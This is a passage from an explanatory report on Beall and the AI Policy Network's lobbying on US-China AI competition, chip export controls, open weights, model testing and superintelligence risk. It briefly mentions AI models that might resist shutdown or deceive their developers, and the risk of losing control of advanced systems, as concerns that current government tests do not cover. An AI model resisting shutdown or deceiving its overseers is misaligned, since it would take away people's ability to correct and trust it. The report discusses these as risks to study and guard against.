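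After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

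At the 2025 hearing, Beall said America needed to know what it wanted from an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, strategic stability and superintelligence. The Shenzhen understanding deals with the weapons, and the incident channel might help in a crisis. But neither limits the development of superintelligence, and Bessent described no means of verification. The governments have begun roughly the kind of dialogue Beall asked the committee for, but they are still far from the bargain he wanted in May 2025.

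### Can America speed up in only one race?

The most obvious objection to Beall's strategy is that both races depend on the same chips, models and companies. A data centre built to serve businesses can also be used to train a more dangerous system, and sales to the Pentagon or to allies help pay for the next frontier model. So the deregulation and wider use of American AI that Beall asks for may bring superintelligence closer.

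In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz liked the two-race framing a lot. He called the race to superintelligence "the race that counts" and thought everyone loses it by default, even if America gets there first. But he noted that Beall, despite his emphasis on superintelligence, also made the fashionable case for spreading the American AI "stack", meaning its chips, cloud services and models.

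Beall came closest to replying during an exchange with the committee about state AI laws. He said that the relative speed of the two countries matters in competing with China, not only the absolute speed of either, and that America could keep accelerating while slowing China down. He added a military saying, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast".

The reply works for the commercial and military race but not for the race against time. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in three years and Chinese companies in four. Delaying China by a year would double the American lead, but American companies would still reach that level in three years. The extra lead makes people safer only if America uses it to pause and work on control while China is too far behind to overtake. The military saying suggests something similar, but Beall did not tell the committee that America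 should ever pause.

Clark questioned whether a trade-off existed. Seat belts and airbags helped carmakers sell more cars, he said, and trustworthy AI would help American companies in the same way. Mowshowitz agreed that this was largely true for now but expected much harder trade-offs later. Mahnken thought that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow America down, and he worried more that the country would not go fast enough. He also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

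That suspicion was mistaken, at least about Chinese experts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a newspaper report from the day before the hearing in which a Chinese AI expert warned of "existential risks" from models that deceive. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace adds that a Shanghai laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Clark called similar to Anthropic's. This doesn't prove that Beijing would slow down in return for American restraint.

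Mahnken's description of China as a "fast follower" also weakens his case for speed. As Mowshowitz pointed out, if China copies whatever America does, it will speed up when America does. By the same logic, if America held back, China would have less to copy.

### Is China racing toward AGI?

Other critics say there is no decisive race. Graylin argues that China mainly wants to spread good-enough AI through its economy, with a national plan to reach 70% of industry within four or five years, and that only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. He points out that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, and argues that a country racing toward AGI would have bought them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites a Chinese expert who saw some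 interest in AGI in China but said it was not driving Communist Party policy.

Another possible explanation for the chip refusal is that China expected a long contest and accepted slower progress in the short term to stop depending on American suppliers. Graylin himself says China wanted to protect its own chipmakers. CNAS takes a middle position. It says AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

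If Graylin is right, the United States and China are not racing each other to superintelligence. Beall's race against time would remain, because American companies could lose control of a system even without a Chinese competitor. But America could then gain time just by slowing its own companies, and would have less need for a treaty first. Beall has not drawn that conclusion in his speeches.

### What verification would require

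Mahnken told the committee that the world was "so far" from an agreement on limits because nobody knew how AI would develop. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and opposes any enforceable limits, because other countries could use them to catch up with or overtake America. It cites as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and notes that the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. This is a good argument against an unverified treaty, but Beall made verification a condition in both versions of his testimony, though he did not say how it would work.

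Inspectors would first need agreed definitions. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to do little more than agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Inspectors would then need to know where the advanced chips are and whether they are being used for a forbidden training run. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recalls that arms control relied on satellites, on-site inspections and exchanges of data. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a new one.

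Because of these difficulties, several proposals start smaller. The Carnegie Endowment would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, and rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Beall's travelling companion also has a modest plan. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, asking the two governments to explore limiting how fast the most capable models advance.

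Beall's red line would be the hardest limit to check. Automated research happens in software inside a company, and from outside it may look like any other heavy use of chips. To detect it, inspectors would probably have to see how a laboratory trains its models and what work it gives them. Chinese inspectors with that much access to American companies would learn many of the secrets that Beall wants to keep from China.

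## What he asks Washington to do

Washington could do most of what Beall wants without an agreement with Beijing. He groups his proposals under three verbs: protect American technology from China, promote its use at home and among allies, and prepare for systems that people may be unable to control. The groups overlap. In the May 2025 talk, he put research on making AI do what people intend under "protect" because he considers it perhaps the most important defensive technology.

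### Protect: chips, cloud services and model weights

The Chip Security Act is the measure closest to becoming law. It would require a way to check where exported AI chips have gone. Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that such measures were "absolutely instrumental" if America was going to sell more of its AI abroad.

The problem is smuggling. Citing a report by CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Beall said that smugglers took an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Later in the hearing he said "over 100,000" without calling it an estimate. Because the trade is covert, the number can indicate only its rough scale. Other evidence of the trade includes the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the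 bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The bill allows several kinds of check, including inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

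Even if the checks are feasible, they might be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose just one kind of check, and that inspections need only be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but these objections rest on the plain wording of the version that a House committee approved in March. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, which would not pay for many inspectors abroad.

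That committee vote was 42 to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

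Chinese researchers can rent time on restricted chips from American cloud companies, so knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Beall says such rentals are legal, and he named Oracle as a company able to sell them. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. He also wants "know-your-customer" rules, under which cloud providers would have to verify who rents their machines, as banks check who opens an account. Without such rules, a ban on remote access would be hard to enforce, since a Chinese laboratory could rent through a front company. The act is not one of the three bills bound for the defence bill, and AIPN was still lobbying on it in mid-2026.

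Beall proposes that the laboratories follow a modified version of the security rules that defence contractors follow for classified work. He would also end research partnerships such as the one between the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University, which he says is affiliated with China's army. Better security would make it harder to steal a model's weights, but contractor rules usually restrict what foreigners may see. Krishnamoorthi told the same hearing that 70% of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, so the laboratories could lose many of the people they rely on if the rules are strict.

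Beall expects the limit on open weights to be "the really hard one". Chip controls are meant to make it difficult for China to train advanced models, but a company that publishes a model's weights gives away the result of the training. Chinese developers can then run and improve the model on the chips they already have. Beall wants the government to set a capability level above which nobody may publish a model's weights. He has not proposed a level, unlike the 2024 action plan, which gives example tiers.

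The argument is strongest when American models are well ahead. If Chinese companies publish models that are nearly as good, as Z.ai did in June 2026, an American limit denies China little and leaves the market for open models to Chinese firms. A limit meant to preserve an American lead would therefore have to rise as Chinese models improve. If the aim is instead to keep weapon-making abilities away from terrorists, the limit could not rise for that reason, and it would fail unless China adopted it too. Beall uses both arguments, speaking of lost advantages in May and of "weaponizable AI systems" in June, so he would have to choose which danger to base the limit on. For now, federal policy encourages open models.

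### Promote: soldiers, exports and electricity

Beall wants the armed forces to get new AI in months instead of years, and in days instead of months. He has not said which purchasing or security rules he would abolish. Military use of AI has grown anyway. The Luma invitation to a Senate panel he joined, *Approaching the National Security Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AI as already embedded in military systems that process intelligence and prioritise targets. Beall wants limits on military AI. At the 2025 hearing, he cited the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as an attempt at "rules of the road" and called a world of killer robots deployed "willy-nilly" a dystopian nightmare.

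He also wants America to sell its chips, cloud services and models abroad before allies turn to Chinese ones. In May he defended the Trump administration's controversial AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates and said that, with the right security, America "might need 20 more such deals". Each deal would put more advanced chips where American officials find them harder to monitor, which is why he links exports to chip tracking. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked about the risks of foreign data centres, Beall said it mattered whether American companies or local authorities controlled the chips. On balance he favoured building abroad in the near term.

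A shortage of electricity is part of the reason. Beall cited estimates that America will be 64 gigawatts short by 2030, and he compared building power plants and data centres to the Interstate Highway and Apollo programmes. Clark told the committee that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50. Beall blamed American regulation for slow construction but did not propose a specific energy law.

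He is enthusiastic about spreading AI through the economy, but he also fears what it will do to work. Asked about jobs at the hearing, he said many AI companies want to replace all humans at all jobs, and he worried about people becoming "unemployable". He thought the industry's promises of a universal basic income would lead to "the gulag". But "protect, promote, prepare" contains nothing on employment.

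### Prepare: testing, research and nationalization

Beall's most concrete request under "prepare" is for a classified government programme to test advanced models for the risks of weaponization and loss of control. He told the committee that members needed data on both before they could make informed choices. Secrecy would let testers use what the government knows about weapons, but it would also stop outside scientists from checking the results.

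Government testing covers only part of this. Clark said in 2025 that the voluntary agreements between companies and the government dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and some cyberattacks. The Trump administration has since introduced a classified test of cyber capabilities. Neither the agreements nor the test is designed to find out whether a model would resist shutdown or deceive its developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. It was still a bill when AIPN reported lobbying on it in July 2026.

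Beall also wants the government to fund alignment research "at levels matching the Manhattan Project", which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Money alone may not be enough, because there is no agreed test for whether a system smarter than its makers will stay under control, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos could test whether their bomb worked. But even some people who reject Beall's forecast support more research. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said he did not think AI was "going to kill us", and then urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

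Nationalization is Beall's last resort. He raised it in the May talk as something he and others "on the libertarian side of the aisle" would hate to contemplate. He did not mention it to the House committee a month later. He would consider it if AGI threatened the constitutional order or gave someone enough power to upset its checks and balances. The government might then run a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with allies able to buy in.

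So nationalization is mainly an answer to private power, and a weak one, because it would move the country's most powerful technology from several companies to the executive branch. That could upset the balance even more. Beall's only safeguard was a "national dialogue" on how to use a safe superintelligence under the Constitution. Nationalization also would not make an uncontrollable system controllable. And it might convince Beijing that America was racing for a permanent advantage, a belief Beall fears could start a war.

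### State laws and the nuclear analogy

At the hearing, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked Beall how the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would affect the industry. Beall called it a "really tough question". He said that complying with "5,000 pieces of State legislation" would slow American companies in the race with China, but that polls showed the public was worried and wanted federal guardrails. Ideally, he said, Congress would pass federal rules that preempt state laws.

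Congress was instead considering a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Beall did not say whether he would accept it. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but said that without one the country should keep the option of acting through the states. On 1 July 2025, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

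Trump tried a different approach in December 2025, signing an executive order that called for one "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed agencies to act against state laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge such laws in court, but by June the Commerce Department had still not published its list of onerous state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticised the administration for targeting state laws well before a federal framework existed. The order responds to the patchwork of state laws that also worries Beall, but it does not include the guardrails he wanted in exchange. Neither he nor AIPN seems to have taken a public position on it.

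Beall used nuclear power as an example to explain to the committee why the industry should welcome federal rules. He said a laissez-faire approach had potentially led to an accident, which led to a "massive regulatory overcorrection", and America lost access to nuclear energy. He argued that sensible rules for AI now could prevent a similar overreaction later. Clark made the same argument without the nuclear example.

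Beall's account fits the history poorly. He did not name the accident, but he presumably meant the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The federal government had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, so its approach was hardly laissez-faire, although for two decades the same agency both promoted and regulated the industry. Utilities were already cancelling reactors years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Nuclear energy still supplies nearly a fifth of America's electricity, so the country did not lose it.

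The nuclear example even counts against his preferred solution, because federal rules already governed reactor safety and preempted state safety standards. The accident and the backlash happened anyway. Beall is probably right that a serious AI accident would produce hasty laws, but the nuclear case suggests that preventing such an accident depends on how good the federal rules are and whether the regulator is independent of the industry.

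### How AIPN works

Daniel Colson founded and runs both AIPN and a sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which conducts polls and research. Beall is president of both. The two are separate partly for legal reasons, since AIPI is a charity and AIPN is a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely.

AIPN tries to talk to lawmakers frankly and in private. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 appeal for donations, its chief operating officer, Starr, reported more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress over the previous year. Most were dinners, divided about equally between the parties. Beall also briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence, and the caucus's vice chair, Ted Lieu, reposted his tweet about it.

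AIPN needed $1.17 million for 2025. When Starr wrote, it had received $629,000 and been pledged another $125,000, all from individual donors. The appeal then raised its full $100,000 target. AIPI is larger, with a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. Over twelve months it received about $2.3 million, including two grants totaling $1.635 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*.

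AIPN also hires outside firms. The Vogel Group advises it on strategy and arranges meetings, and the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol, whose team includes the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, works on intelligence issues. Legis1 counted $349,000 in disclosed lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, of which AIPN spent $264,000 itself and paid Skyline $85,000. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives $130,000 for Skyline over four filings. By comparison, OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

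The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, names seven lobbyists but not Beall. It covers all three chip bills, the Remote Access Security Act, protection for AI whistleblowers, reporting of AI incidents, and money for alignment research and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Such reports list the bills a group lobbied on but not which ones it supported. This one focuses heavily on "protect" and "prepare".

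Beall also makes his case in public. He co-wrote a New York Post article headlined "We need guardrails for artificial superintelligence — before it's too late", and Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted his nuclear argument. His emphasis can differ when he speaks to lawmakers. At the April 2026 House roundtable, six days before he arrived in Shanghai, the only remark attributed to him was a warning that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. The Senate panel later that spring or summer may have been a more sympathetic setting. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds gave opening remarks, and Beall appeared with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra.

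### What AIPN has achieved

AIPI says that very few people in Congress were discussing AGI, superintelligence or loss of control at the start of 2025, and that more than 30 members have since engaged seriously with these subjects. It says it deserves "substantial credit" for much of the change and calls Beall's testimony an inflection point. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by another advocate, counts 40 members, up from a handful in early 2023. The two counts use different criteria, but both suggest that interest has grown.

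The reasons are much less certain. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix*, warned about AGI and announced a bill on AGI safety before Beall spoke. AIPN's dinners might have contributed, but the conversations were private and there is no public record of them. A clearer sign of influence came later that morning, when Nathaniel Moran repeated Beall's advice on remote access and open models as specific ways to win the race.

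AIPN's part in the chip bills is also hard to isolate, because it joined a coalition that already had powerful members. It was lobbying on the Chip Security Act early in 2026, but the AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed in April does not mention the AI Overwatch Act or the MATCH Act. Both appear in the July report. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills, and China hawks had been pushing them for months, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

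Another bill on AIPN's list, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May 2026. It would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, and its backers include Warner and Rounds, the senators who opened Beall's panel (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That shows AIPN had access to relevant senators, but a bill against smuggling to China would have had plenty of support without AIPN. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be a better test of AIPN's influence because it addresses the concern that sets the group apart from the China hawks.
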